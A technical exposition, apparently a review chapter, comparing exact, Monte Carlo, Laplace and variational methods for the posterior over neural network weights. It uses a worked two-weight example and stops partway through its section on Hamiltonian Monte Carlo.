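# Approximating the posterior over a neural network's weights: exact solutions, Monte Carlo, Laplace and variational methods compared

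## What the posterior over weights is and why it is hard to compute

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits a set of examples, while a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all possible settings. Settings that fit the examples about equally well can still give different predictions for a new input, and how much the predictions differ indicates how uncertain the answer is. According to *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020), the main reason to build such a network is that this uncertainty can be estimated by comparing the predictions of sampled settings.

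In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) trace the Bayesian approach to neural networks to MacKay and Neal. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) put error bars on a network's weights and outputs and compared models by the probability they assign to the data. In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal (1996) worked out what a distribution over weights implies about the functions a network computes, and used random sampling to make the models usable.

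### Bayes' rule for a network

Write w for the full list of weights and D for the data. The prior p(w) is a distribution over weights that the modeller fixes before seeing any data, most often an independent Gaussian for each weight. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed outputs if the network has weights w. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

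p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator is the evidence (many papers call it the marginal likelihood). It is the likelihood averaged over the prior:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

The evidence is a single number that does not depend on w. Dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to one. MacKay also used it to compare models. A very flexible network spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it can assign only a little to the observed one.

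For a new input x′, the predictive distribution averages the network's prediction over the posterior:

p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, w) p(w | D) dw

Most users want the posterior so they can compute this last integral. Some experiments raise the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and T below 1 gives a sharper distribution, which *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) and other papers call a cold posterior.

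Ordinary training is closer to all this than it looks. Take the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule:

−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w) + log p(D)

The first term on the right is the usual training loss: squared error if the noise is Gaussian, cross-entropy for classification. If the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ², the second term is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by 1/(2τ²), plus a constant. That is the penalty practitioners know as weight decay. The third term is constant in w. So a training run that minimises loss plus weight decay, and converges, ends at a local peak (a mode) of the posterior. Statisticians call the weight setting there the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate. (One practical trap: most code averages the loss over the N examples instead of summing it, and the penalty then has to shrink by a factor of N as well.)

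That calculation does not need the evidence, p(D), because an optimiser only compares one setting of the weights with another, and p(D) cancels from the comparison. This makes training computationally feasible, but it gives a single setting of the weights and does not show how much probability lies elsewhere.

### A network with two weights

The smallest example that shows the trouble is the network f(x) = w1·w2·x, which multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. It can represent only straight lines through the origin, with slope w1·w2. One weight would do the same work, and the surplus weight is what makes the example useful. Give both weights standard normal priors, and suppose there is a single observation, y = 1 at x = 1, with noise of variance 0.1. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is

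U(w1, w2) = 5(1 − w1·w2)² + (w1² + w2²)/2

where the 5 is 1/(2 × 0.1). Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, start from the same network with nearly the same data, and their argument locates the peaks. Fix the slope s = w1·w2. The first term of U is then fixed too, and only the penalty can vary. Since (w1² + w2²)/2 is never smaller than |w1·w2|, with equality only when the two weights have the same magnitude, the best setting for any slope is the balanced one. For balanced weights and a positive slope, U reduces to 5(1 − s)² + s, which is smallest at s = 0.9. Each weight therefore has magnitude √0.9, and the posterior has two peaks, at w1 = w2 = 0.949 and at w1 = w2 = −0.949. The slope at the peaks falls short of the observed 1 because the prior penalises large weights. At the origin, midway between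 them, the density is about 1/57 of its height at either peak.

Both peaks give the same function, f(x) = 0.9x. They are therefore separate points in weight space, the set of weight settings (here a plane), but the same point in function space, the set of functions those settings produce (here a line of possible slopes).

The distinction matters when summarising a posterior. By symmetry, the posterior means of w1 and w2 are both exactly zero, but a network with both weights at zero predicts zero everywhere, which fits the observation badly. Averaging the predictions avoids this problem because the two peaks predict the same thing. Kobialka and colleagues note that, under a symmetric prior, the posterior mean is zero for every weight whose sign can flip without changing the function. *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023) compares two approximate posteriors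 for a larger, three-layer network on a small regression problem, and they differ in weight space but behave similarly as functions.

### Where the difficulty comes from

If w2 is held fixed in the example, the model is linear in w1, so a Gaussian prior with Gaussian noise gives an exactly Gaussian posterior that can be written in closed form. When both weights vary, the model depends on their product w1·w2, and the posterior is no longer Gaussian. Deep networks have the same problem many times over. *VIKING* (2025) notes that the individual layers are mathematically simple, but composing them makes the posterior impossible to solve analytically for any interesting model.

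Without a formula, one could lay a grid over weight space, evaluate prior times likelihood at every grid point, and add up the results. With 100 points per weight, two weights need 10^4 evaluations, which a laptop finishes at once, but fifty weights need 10^100. The statistical case study *probabilistic computation* gives the general count as N^D evaluations for N points in each of D dimensions, and concludes that exhaustive methods are largely limited to one or two dimensions. Even a network with fifty weights is tiny. The smallest network in the image experiments of *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) has 392 parameters, and a standard image classifier such as ResNet-18 has about 11 million.

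Evaluating the density mainly near its peak is not enough to compute the integral, because the integral depends on volume as well as density. The same case study illustrates this with a box divided into thirds along every axis. The central piece holds a third of the volume in one dimension, a ninth in two, and about one part in 59,000 in ten. In high dimensions almost all of the volume lies away from the centre, so regions of much lower density can contribute most of the probability, and even a precise MAP estimate does not give the integral.

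The posterior's shape also makes it hard to compute, and much of this difficulty comes from symmetries. Laurent and colleagues define a weight-space symmetry as a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. The simplest example is permutation, which reorders a layer's hidden units and moves each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings. If the activation function is tanh, flipping the signs of a unit's weights also leaves the output unchanged, as in the two-weight network, so this one small layer has about 3.7 billion equivalent settings. When the prior is the same for all units, every permuted copy has the same posterior density, so Laurent and colleagues write the posterior as an equally weighted mixture of copies.

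Scaling symmetry, by contrast, changes the prior density. The common ReLU activation outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged but changes the sum of squared weights. The posterior therefore has a ridge along these equivalent settings, and its height varies with the prior. In the two-weight network, the setting (2, 0.45) and its mirror image (0.45, 2) both have slope 0.9, the same as at the peaks, and a posterior density 30% of the peak value. Halfway along the straight line between them, the slope is 1.5 and the density falls to 16% of the peak value. The ridge follows a hyperbola, and together the two ridges give the posterior a shape that Kobialka and colleagues liken to a butterfly. A Gaussian has elliptical contours, so it cannot follow this curve.

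In principle, weight decay determines the scale of the weights, since only the balanced setting can be a peak, but training may not reach that setting. Laurent and colleagues took small networks trained with weight decay and used convex optimisation to find each one's rescaling with the smallest sum of squares. None of the trained networks had reached it. This is a reason for some caution about the term "MAP estimate", which in the literature often refers to wherever the optimiser stopped on the ridge.

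Even a very small network can have a posterior with several peaks. *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) uses one with two hidden neurons and seven parameters as a test case for this reason. Missing a peak removes its predictions from the average, but this makes no difference if the peak is a symmetric copy of one the method already covers, because both represent the same function. The number of peaks in weight space therefore doesn't show whether missing some of them would change the predictions.

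Kobialka and colleagues give evidence that adding weights does not always make the posterior more difficult. They widen the example to M hidden units, so that the slope is a sum of M products. Rotations of the weights now leave the function and the Gaussian prior unchanged, which joins the isolated peaks into a continuous set. Each unit contributes on average only 1/M of the slope, so the covariance between its two weights shrinks in the same proportion, and a plot of any one pair loses its butterfly shape and looks more like the prior. They see similar smoothing in samples from wide ReLU networks. However, the number of dimensions still grows, and the smooth plots hide some structure. On the airfoil regression dataset, the sampled weights kept substantial correlations even though many weights individually resembled their priors.

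### What the approximations do, and how they go wrong

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods generate a sequence of weight settings that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They need only the product p(D | w) p(w), not the evidence. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most exacting of these methods in common use, can supply a reference posterior, meaning samples good enough to judge other methods against where no exact solution exists. Samplers that need less computation estimate gradients from small batches of data and usually skip the step that corrects their errors. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian at the MAP estimate and sets its width from the curvature there. Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starts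 and averages their predictions. In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) regard it as a strong baseline but a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

When one of these methods predicts badly, the cause may be the choice of likelihood and prior or the computation of the posterior. The thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) makes this distinction and adds that nobody really knows what the usual priors mean for neural networks. A poor model or prior harms predictions even if the posterior is computed perfectly. For example, the two-weight network predicts zero at x = 0 for every setting of its weights, so if the true relation has an intercept, the exact posterior's prediction there will be wrong and show no uncertainty. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) describes how overly restrictive models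 become "confidently wrong" in this way. Its results suggest that the full Bayesian predictive distribution of more flexible networks may also be poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities do not match how often events occur.

A poor approximation of the posterior is a separate source of error, and drawing more samples doesn't remove it. If a Gaussian is fitted to one wing of the butterfly-shaped posterior, a million samples from it will give precise estimates of averages under the Gaussian, but those averages can differ from the ones under the posterior.

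Using too few samples is the easiest problem to fix. The standard error of an average over S independent draws is the standard deviation of the averaged quantity divided by √S. If a prediction varies across the posterior with standard deviation 0.3, then 100 draws leave an error of about 0.03, and 10,000 draws about 0.003. Successive draws from a Markov chain are correlated, so they usually reduce the error less than the same number of independent draws would. *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) treats sampling error as a further approximation, in addition to any error in the approximate posterior itself.

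For samplers, the last two errors need some care to separate. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) splits a sampler's error into three parts. Initialisation error remains while the chains still reflect their starting points, and fades as they run. Discretisation error comes from simulating continuous motion in finite steps. It shifts the distribution that the chain converges to, so running the chain longer does not remove it. Monte Carlo error comes from using a finite number of draws. A sampler without a correction step can therefore produce many samples and still approximate the posterior poorly.

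Accuracy on held-out data depends on all of these together. An approximation that is too narrow can compensate for a prior that is too wide, so a good test score is weak evidence that a method has approximated the posterior well.

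## Networks small or simple enough to solve exactly

Comparing an approximation with the posterior itself is a more direct check. This requires a network simple enough for its posterior to have a formula, or small enough for brute force to work. The two-weight network is both.

### Solving the two-weight network

Hold w1 fixed, and the network's output at x = 1 is a constant times w2. Since w2 is standard normal, y is then Gaussian with mean zero and variance w1² + 0.1, where the 0.1 comes from the noise. Averaging over w1 gives the evidence:

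p(D) = ∫ N(w; 0, 1) N(1; 0, 0.1 + w²) dw = 0.154

Here N(a; m, v) is the density at a of a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The integral is over one variable, so it is easy to compute numerically. 33 evenly spaced points between −4 and 4 are enough to give 0.154.

The integrand divided by 0.154 is the posterior density of w1, which has two mirror-image humps. Among positive values, w1 has mean 1.00 and standard deviation 0.51. Given w1, the other weight, w2, is Gaussian with mean w1/(w1² + 0.1) and variance 0.1/(w1² + 0.1). Its mean is 1.43 and its standard deviation 0.53 at w1 = 0.5, compared with 0.49 and 0.16 at w1 = 2. The joint density peaks at w1 = 0.949, but the density of w1 alone peaks near 0.72, because the ridge of high joint density covers a wider range of w2 there.

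Exact sampling is now easy, because we can draw w1 from its one-dimensional density and then draw w2 from the Gaussian for that value of w1. Each pair is independent of the others, so there is no Markov chain that might fail to converge.

Predictions depend only on the slope s = w1·w2. Its prior density is K0(|s|)/π, where K0 is a modified Bessel function that goes to infinity at zero and falls off roughly exponentially for large arguments. Multiplying by the likelihood gives a posterior density proportional to K0(|s|)·exp(−5(1 − s)²), with mean 0.84 and standard deviation 0.33. About 0.084 of the 0.108 variance comes from uncertainty about w2 with w1 held fixed, and the remaining 0.024 comes from uncertainty about w1.

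The slope density also shows that a high peak can contain little probability. It is infinite at s = 0, even though the density over the weights is low at the origin, because every setting on either axis of the weight plane gives slope zero. Yet the posterior probability that the slope lies within 0.05 of zero is under 1%. Changing coordinates from weights to slope moves peaks without changing probabilities or averages, so the other peak of the slope density is at 0.85, whereas the MAP weights give a slope of 0.90.

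### Sampling from the prior

Half the weights can be integrated out by hand in only a few networks, but rejection sampling doesn't require such a formula. It draws a weight setting from the prior, computes its likelihood, and keeps it with probability equal to that likelihood divided by the largest possible likelihood. Settings are therefore kept in proportion to prior times likelihood, so those kept are independent, exact draws from the posterior. The fraction kept is the evidence divided by the largest likelihood, which for the two-weight network is 0.154/1.262, or about 12%.

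Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, used rejection sampling for networks with three hidden layers on a small dataset. Out of two million proposals at each width, they kept 3,187 with one unit per layer, 6,796 with ten, 8,348 with a hundred and 8,596 with a thousand. The widest network, with about two million weights, had the highest acceptance rate, 0.43%. Whether rejection works depends on how much of the prior's probability falls on functions that fit the data, not on the number of weights.

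That share shrinks as data accumulate. If the observation in the two-weight example is repeated n times, the likelihood as a function of the slope narrows by a factor of √n while the prior does not change, so the acceptance rate falls from 12% to about 1% at n = 100. These data can determine only the slope. If the data determine ten independent features of the function, each contributes a factor of √n, and a hundredfold increase in data divides the acceptance rate by 10^10.

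Noise can make this much worse. Hron and colleagues use the likelihood of a perfect fit as the upper bound, which is always valid but may be far too high. With 100 noisy observations, even the weights that generated the data would typically be accepted with probability around e^(−50), since their residuals are as large as the noise. A tighter bound would help, but finding one requires finding the best-fitting weights.

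Prior draws can also estimate the evidence. Since the evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior, one can draw S settings from the prior and average their likelihoods:

p(D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(D | w_s)

For the two-weight network, 10,000 draws from the prior give an evidence estimate of 0.154, with a standard error of about 0.003. The same draws, weighted by their likelihoods, can be used to estimate any posterior average, and the evidence estimate can later be used to score a variational approximation. Hron and colleagues note that Aitchison used prior sampling in 2020 to estimate evidence.

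This estimator is unbiased, but individual runs can be far from the true evidence. Suppose one prior draw in a million fits the data and the rest have negligible likelihood. About 99% of runs of 10,000 draws then contain no draw that fits, so their estimates are near zero. In the other 1%, usually one draw fits and the estimate is about 100 times too large. The spread among the draws in a typical run doesn't reveal the error.

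Nested sampling, which John Skilling proposed in 2004, moves toward the region of high likelihood in stages. The algorithm starts with a set of "live" points drawn from the prior, as *Accelerated Bayesian inference using deep learning* (2019) describes. At each step it removes the point with the lowest likelihood and replaces it with a fresh prior draw whose likelihood is higher. The removed points, suitably weighted, become posterior samples. According to *Deep Learning and genetic algorithms for cosmological Bayesian inference speed-up* (2024), the evidence equals a one-dimensional integral of the likelihood over X, the share of the prior that remains. With n live points, each replacement shrinks X by a factor of about 1 − 1/n. With a thousand live points, the algorithm therefore reaches the ten-billionth of the prior with the highest likelihood after roughly 23,000 replacements, whereas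 plain prior sampling would need about ten billion draws to land there once.

The hard step is drawing the replacement point, which must be an independent draw from the prior with a likelihood above a steadily rising floor. Implementations either use rejection sampling from a region drawn around the live points or run a short Markov chain. Rejection becomes inefficient in many dimensions, and a chain that moves too little leaves the new point close to an old one, which biases the result. Nested sampling on a network is therefore only near-exact, and the computation it requires has limited it to small networks. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020) used 1,000 live points. Run time grows in proportion to the number of live points, while sampling error falls with its inverse square root. Among the 45 networks with hidden layers, those whose hyperparameters could vary formed a clearly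 separate group from those with fixed hyperparameters when the evidence was plotted against test loss, and they also predicted better.

### Hidden weights from a fixed list

The solution of the two-weight network relied on the last layer being linear, as it is in ordinary regression networks. Once the hidden weights are fixed, the last hidden layer turns each input into a fixed vector of features, and Bayesian linear regression on those features is exact. The integral over the hidden weights remains difficult. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk turn this integral into a sum by using a prior that allows the hidden weights only J settings, Θ_1 to Θ_J, with prior probabilities ρ_1 to ρ_J. The p last-layer weights keep independent Gaussian priors with variance 1/p.

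Let Φ_j be the matrix of features that setting Θ_j gives for the n training inputs, with one column per input, and let φ_j be its feature vector for a new input. With noise variance γ² and training outputs Y, the predictive distribution is exactly

p(y′ | x′, D) = Σ_j π_j N(y′; m_j, v_j)

where

m_j = φ_jᵀ Φ_j (Φ_jᵀΦ_j + pγ²I)⁻¹ Y

v_j = γ² + γ² φ_jᵀ (Φ_jΦ_jᵀ + pγ²I)⁻¹ φ_j

π_j ∝ ρ_j N(Y; 0, Φ_jᵀΦ_j/p + γ²I)

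The last line weights each candidate by its prior probability times its evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over the last layer's weights. In the two-weight network, each candidate is a value of w1, the feature is w1 itself, and the evidence is N(1; 0, 0.1 + w1²). The earlier sum of the integrand at 33 points used this method with J = 33.

Fisher and Marzouk tested whether different peaks in weight space lead to different predictions or the same one. They took ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, drew J = 200,000 candidates from a Gaussian, and varied the number of inputs d (10, 100 or 1,000), the training set size n and the width p, with n and p each between half and twice d. At d = 10, up to 98% of the candidates had a weight π_j above one in a million for some choices of n and p. At larger d, with n close to p, often only one candidate did, and the predictive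 distribution had a single peak.

They attribute this to the last layer. If p is well above n, the last layer can fit the data with almost any features, so many candidates do about equally well. If n is well above p, no candidate fits well and many are similarly poor. Near n = p, small differences between features matter a great deal, and one candidate tends to outperform the rest. The average weight among 200,000 candidates is five in a million, and a candidate can pass the counting threshold with only a fifth of that. The count measures how widely the weight spreads, not the number of visible peaks, although the plotted distributions for d = 100 do have several.

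There is another reason to doubt the single survivors near n = p. Drawing candidates from a Gaussian and weighting them by their evidence is prior sampling with the last layer integrated out, and prior sampling leaves a single survivor when it has too few draws. Fisher and Marzouk tested this by constructing candidates that fit the data equally well. They derived a target for the hidden features, partly by conjecture, and generated 1,000 settings that reach it by combining ten rotations of the features, ten choices of the negative values that the ReLU sets to zero, and ten choices of the part of the input weights that remains free. All 1,000 have the same training error and evidence, but their predictions at new inputs differ, including at n = p, and symmetry does not explain the differences. With this prior, the predictive variance did not shrink as n, p and d grew together, and at n = 0.7d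 it increased.

This result is exact for the discrete prior, but most people use a continuous one. A continuous prior would include weight settings between the candidates, and these might fill the gaps between the predictive peaks until only one broad peak remained. Fisher and Marzouk raise this possibility themselves, and note that an approximation built around one good candidate would still be too narrow in that case. They also found that the predictive variance can depend on J, although the pattern of surviving candidates looked similar at J = 20, 2,000 and 200,000. For classification, the integral over the last layer has no closed form, so they approximate it, and the mixture is no longer exact. The method is therefore a suitable reference for regression, provided the approximation being tested uses the same discrete prior.

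### Deep linear networks

Without activation functions, every layer can keep a continuous prior. The resulting deep linear network multiplies its input by a chain of weight matrices, and the two-weight network is the smallest example. As in that example, the posterior over the weights is not Gaussian, even though the network computes only linear functions of its input.

The first step is the prior over outputs. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks*, derived it for fully connected networks with no biases and independent Gaussian weights, at a single input. With one hidden layer of n units and one output h, the density is

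p(h) ∝ |h|^((n−1)/2) K_((n−1)/2)(|h|/κ)

where κ is the product of the two layers' prior standard deviations and the length of the input. Setting n = 1 and κ = 1 gives K0(|h|)/π, the slope density of the two-weight network.

For deeper networks the Bessel function gives way to a Meijer G-function. The definition looks forbidding, but the form these networks need is fairly simple:

G(z | b_1, …, b_m) = (1/2πi) ∫ z^(−s) Γ(b_1 + s) ··· Γ(b_m + s) ds

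The integral runs along a path in the complex plane, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. Each layer contributes one gamma factor because the size of the output is a product of independent random factors, one per layer, and the moment of such a product is the product of the factors' moments. With m = 1 and b_1 = 0 the function is e^(−z), which gives the Gaussian density of a single layer. With m = 2 and both parameters zero it is 2K0(2√z). Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021) independently obtained the same kind of formula in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* by adding one layer at a time. Each layer's values are Gaussian given the layer below, and integrating over the layer below turns one Meijer G-function into another.

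Both groups extend the result to ReLU networks. At a single input, some hidden units are active and the rest output zero, and the active ones form a smaller linear network. The prior is therefore a mixture of linear-network priors, weighted by the probability of each number of active units, plus a point mass at zero for the case where some layer has no active unit. With a ReLU on the hidden unit of the two-weight network, half the prior sits at output zero and half follows K0, so the evidence is half of 0.0085 plus half of 0.154, or 0.081. The posterior probability that the unit is switched off is about 5%.

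These priors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the tails get heavier with depth. The two-weight slope has about a 2% chance of exceeding 3 in magnitude, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian with the same variance. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan show that the usual large-width corrections to the Gaussian do not reproduce these tails at any finite order.

For the two-weight network, the prior over the output at a single input is enough, because that output determines the whole function. In general, a posterior requires the joint prior over the outputs at all the training inputs and the new input. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2023) solves this case for linear networks of any depth and any hidden widths. The result assumes one output, Gaussian weights, training inputs of full rank, no more training examples than input dimensions, and zero noise, which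 restricts the posterior to functions that fit the data perfectly. The evidence is then a Meijer G-function times an explicit factor, and the predictive variance is a ratio of two such functions. For the two-weight data, the evidence is K0(1)/π = 0.134 with zero noise, compared with 0.154 at noise variance 0.1.

The predictive mean in their solution is the smallest-norm linear fit to the data, whatever the network's depth and widths. Only the spread depends on the architecture, so checking an approximation's predictive mean here would reveal almost nothing about its posterior.

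To see what the spread does, give the two-weight network a second input, f(x) = w2·(a1·x1 + a2·x2), with standard normal priors on all three weights, and observe y without noise at (1, 0). At (0, 1) the predictive mean is zero, and the ratio of Meijer G-functions reduces to

variance = |y|·K1(|y|)/K0(|y|)

where K1 is the next Bessel function in the family. Before any data the variance is 1. Observing y = 1 raises it to 1.43, and y = 3 raises it to 3.47, although the observation did not involve a2 at all. A large y suggests a large w2, and w2 multiplies a2 as well. In ordinary linear regression with independent priors the variance at (0, 1) would stay at 1 for every y.

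Hanin and Zlokapa then study the limit where dataset size, width and depth all grow, with width growing fastest. With a fixed prior variance of the right scale, the posterior depends on the network's shape only through depth × dataset size / width, and the evidence increases with that ratio. They take this as a Bayesian reason to prefer deeper networks, but the result is established only for linear networks.

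Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues (2024) drop two of these restrictions in *Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks with multiple outputs*, allowing Gaussian noise and several outputs. They write the predictive distribution as a mixture of Gaussians. With one output, each hidden layer contributes a single positive random number with a gamma distribution, and given these numbers, prediction is standard Gaussian regression. A network with three hidden layers of a thousand units each then requires a three-dimensional integral instead of one over two million weights. In the two-weight network, w1² corresponds to the random number.

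With D outputs, each layer contributes a random D × D covariance matrix from the Wishart distribution. For ten outputs, each matrix has 55 distinct entries, so evaluating the exact formula would itself require sampling. The theorem requires every hidden layer to have more units than there are outputs, and the training inputs and the new input to be linearly independent. The two-weight network does not quite meet these conditions, but its integral has the same form. A similar result covers convolutional networks with one output, one-dimensional inputs that wrap around at the ends, and more channels in each layer than input positions.

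With even a slight nonlinearity, the solution is no longer exact. *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2024) uses an activation equal to the identity plus a small cubic term that shrinks with depth. It expands the solution in powers of 1/width and computes the series to first order, at what it calls "a physics level of rigor".

### The infinite-width limit

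Nonlinear networks have an exactly solvable posterior in the limit of infinite width. Neal showed that if a network with one hidden layer has suitably scaled Gaussian weights, its prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process as the layer widens. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Later work extended the result to deep, convolutional and attention networks. With Gaussian noise, the posterior of a Gaussian process has a closed form, and computing it requires inverting one matrix with a row for each training example.

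Hron and colleagues proved that the posterior converges too, which convergence of the prior alone does not guarantee. Their proof covers any likelihood that is continuous and bounded and depends on the weights only through the network's outputs at the training inputs. In their rejection samples, the mean and variance of the exact finite-network posterior approached those of the Gaussian process as the width grew from 1 to 1,000. They stayed clearly different from the predictions of the neural tangent kernel, the corresponding limit for wide networks trained by gradient descent.

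At small widths the limit is only an approximation. As the two-weight network is widened with the variance of its slope held fixed, the slope's prior approaches a standard normal. Under that limiting prior, the single observation gives a slope of 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and an evidence of 0.241. The exact values for the original network are 0.84, 0.33 and 0.154. In the two-input example, the limit also removes the effect of the observation at (1, 0) on the variance at (0, 1). After observing y = 3, that variance is 3.47 with one hidden unit, about 1.08 with a hundred, and exactly 1 in the limit. An infinitely wide network of this kind does not adjust its hidden features to the data, and Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan give this as the main reason for studying finite ones.

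The infinite-width limit cannot serve as a reference in weight space. Hron and colleagues show that, under the standard scaling, the posterior of each weight collapses to zero. Moving the scaling from the prior into the network makes nearly every weight's posterior converge to its prior instead. They note that neither result describes the weights of a finite-width network. An approximation can match the Gaussian process only in its predictions, and only for networks wide enough that the gap between finite and infinite width is smaller than the error under study.

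### Hardness results and provable samplers

None of this yields an efficient exact method for an ordinary nonlinear network, and complexity theory gives some reason to doubt that a general one exists. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) describes a construction by Gupta and colleagues in which the prior is easy to sample, but no efficient algorithm can sample the posterior after a noisy linear measurement. The result assumes that strong one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (2024) shows similar hardness using the Ising model, a physics model of interacting binary spins, and finds that the hardness remains when a smooth prior replaces the binary one. It concludes that a method with provable guarantees must restrict the measurements or exploit structure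 in the prior.

Both are worst-case results about posterior sampling in general, and they don't transfer directly to neural networks. Their constructions combine a complicated prior with a linear measurement. If the prior were Gaussian, the posterior would be Gaussian too. A Bayesian neural network usually has a simple Gaussian prior and a likelihood that is complicated because the network is. The results rule out a single algorithm that samples efficiently from every posterior, but they leave open which network posteriors are hard to sample.

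McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, obtain a positive result for networks with one hidden layer of K neurons, each with d inputs. They fix the outer weights and give each neuron's inner weights a uniform prior over vectors whose entries have absolute values summing to at most one. The activation must be smooth, such as tanh or a squared ReLU. Fixing the outer weights removes the product structure of the two-weight network, so the remaining difficulty comes from the activation function.

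One approach aims to sample only from log-concave densities, whose logarithms curve downward everywhere. Such a density has no separate peaks, and known Markov chain methods can sample it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the dimension. The network posterior is not log-concave, because the curvature of its log density has two terms and only one of them is never positive. The other, made of residuals times the second derivative of the activation, can have either sign.

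To cancel the second term, McDonald and Barron introduce an auxiliary variable for every pair of a training example i and a neuron k:

ξ_ik = w_k·x_i + Gaussian noise of variance 1/ρ

Conditioning on these variables adds downward curvature of strength ρ to each troublesome term. If ρ is large enough, the distribution of the weights given ξ is log-concave. A sampler first draws ξ from its marginal distribution, then draws the weights given ξ. Averaging over ξ recovers the original posterior exactly.

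The first stage needs the distribution of ξ to be log-concave as well. McDonald and Barron prove this, for a bounded version of ξ, when

K·d ≥ C(βN)²

where N is the number of observations, β is the inverse of the noise variance for an ordinary posterior, and C depends on the range of the data and the scale of the network. This is a demanding condition. A thousand observations with noise variance 0.1 give βN = 10,000, so the network needs at least 10^8 weights, multiplied by C. A second condition keeps K below roughly βN divided by a logarithm, so most of the size has to come from the number of inputs.

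The theorem also does not show that the sampled posterior predicts well. McDonald and Barron have separate guarantees on prediction error for a discrete version of the prior, which places the weights on a grid. Those guarantees need a coarse grid, but fast sampling needs a fine one, and McDonald and Barron could not get both at once. Their earlier paper, *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (2024), uses the same coupling to build a network one neuron at a time, with a separate posterior for each neuron, a method they call Greedy Bayes. With a Gaussian prior of small enough variance, the distribution of ξ is log-concave for any number of inputs. However, because the neurons are added in sequence, the samples do not come from the joint posterior over all the weights.

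## Running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to build a reference

A long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the closest available substitute for the exact posterior of an ordinary nonlinear network. Physicists introduced HMC in 1987 to simulate quantum chromodynamics, and its first statistical use was on neural networks (Neal, 2011, *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*).

HMC's advantage over simpler Markov chain methods is that each proposal moves the weights farther. Random-walk Metropolis adds a small random change to the weights and then accepts or rejects the result. The changes have to be small because the posterior is narrow in some directions. They also point in random directions, so n of them move the weights a distance that grows only as √n. HMC keeps moving in the same direction for many steps, so the distance grows as n. When Neal ran both methods for the same computing time on a Gaussian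 with 100 variables, HMC's errors in most of the estimated means were about ten times smaller.

### From one sample to the next

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is U(w), the negative log posterior up to a constant. The particle also has a momentum p, with one component per weight, and its total energy is

H(w, p) = U(w) + |p|²/2

One iteration goes as follows:

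1. Draw a fresh momentum, each component from a standard normal.
2. Simulate the particle's motion for L leapfrog steps of size ε. Each leapfrog step consists of three updates:
   - p ← p − (ε/2)∇U(w)
   - w ← w + εp
   - p ← p − (ε/2)∇U(w)
3. Accept the final weights with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)), where ΔH is the change in total energy. After a rejection, record the old weights again.

Backpropagation computes the gradient ∇U as it does in training with weight decay, but over the whole dataset. The last update of one leapfrog step and the first update of the next use the same gradient, so each step requires one gradient evaluation.

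For the two-weight network, we start at weights (0.9, 0.9) with momentum (0.5, −0.2) and step size ε = 0.1. Both components of the gradient are −0.81, so the first half-step changes the momentum to (0.5405, −0.1595). The full step moves the weights to (0.954, 0.884). The gradient there is (−0.430, −0.610), so the second half-step changes the momentum to (0.562, −0.129). Total energy falls from 1.1355 to 1.1347, so HMC accepts the move with certainty. With ε = 0.5 and the same start, the energy rises by 0.334, so HMC accepts the move with probability exp(−0.334), or 72%.

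If HMC simulated the motion exactly, it would conserve energy and accept every proposal. Leapfrog conserves energy only approximately, so the method needs an accept-reject step, as *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* (2010) explains. That step makes the posterior the chain's stationary distribution, which means that if the current weights are a draw from the posterior, the next ones are too.

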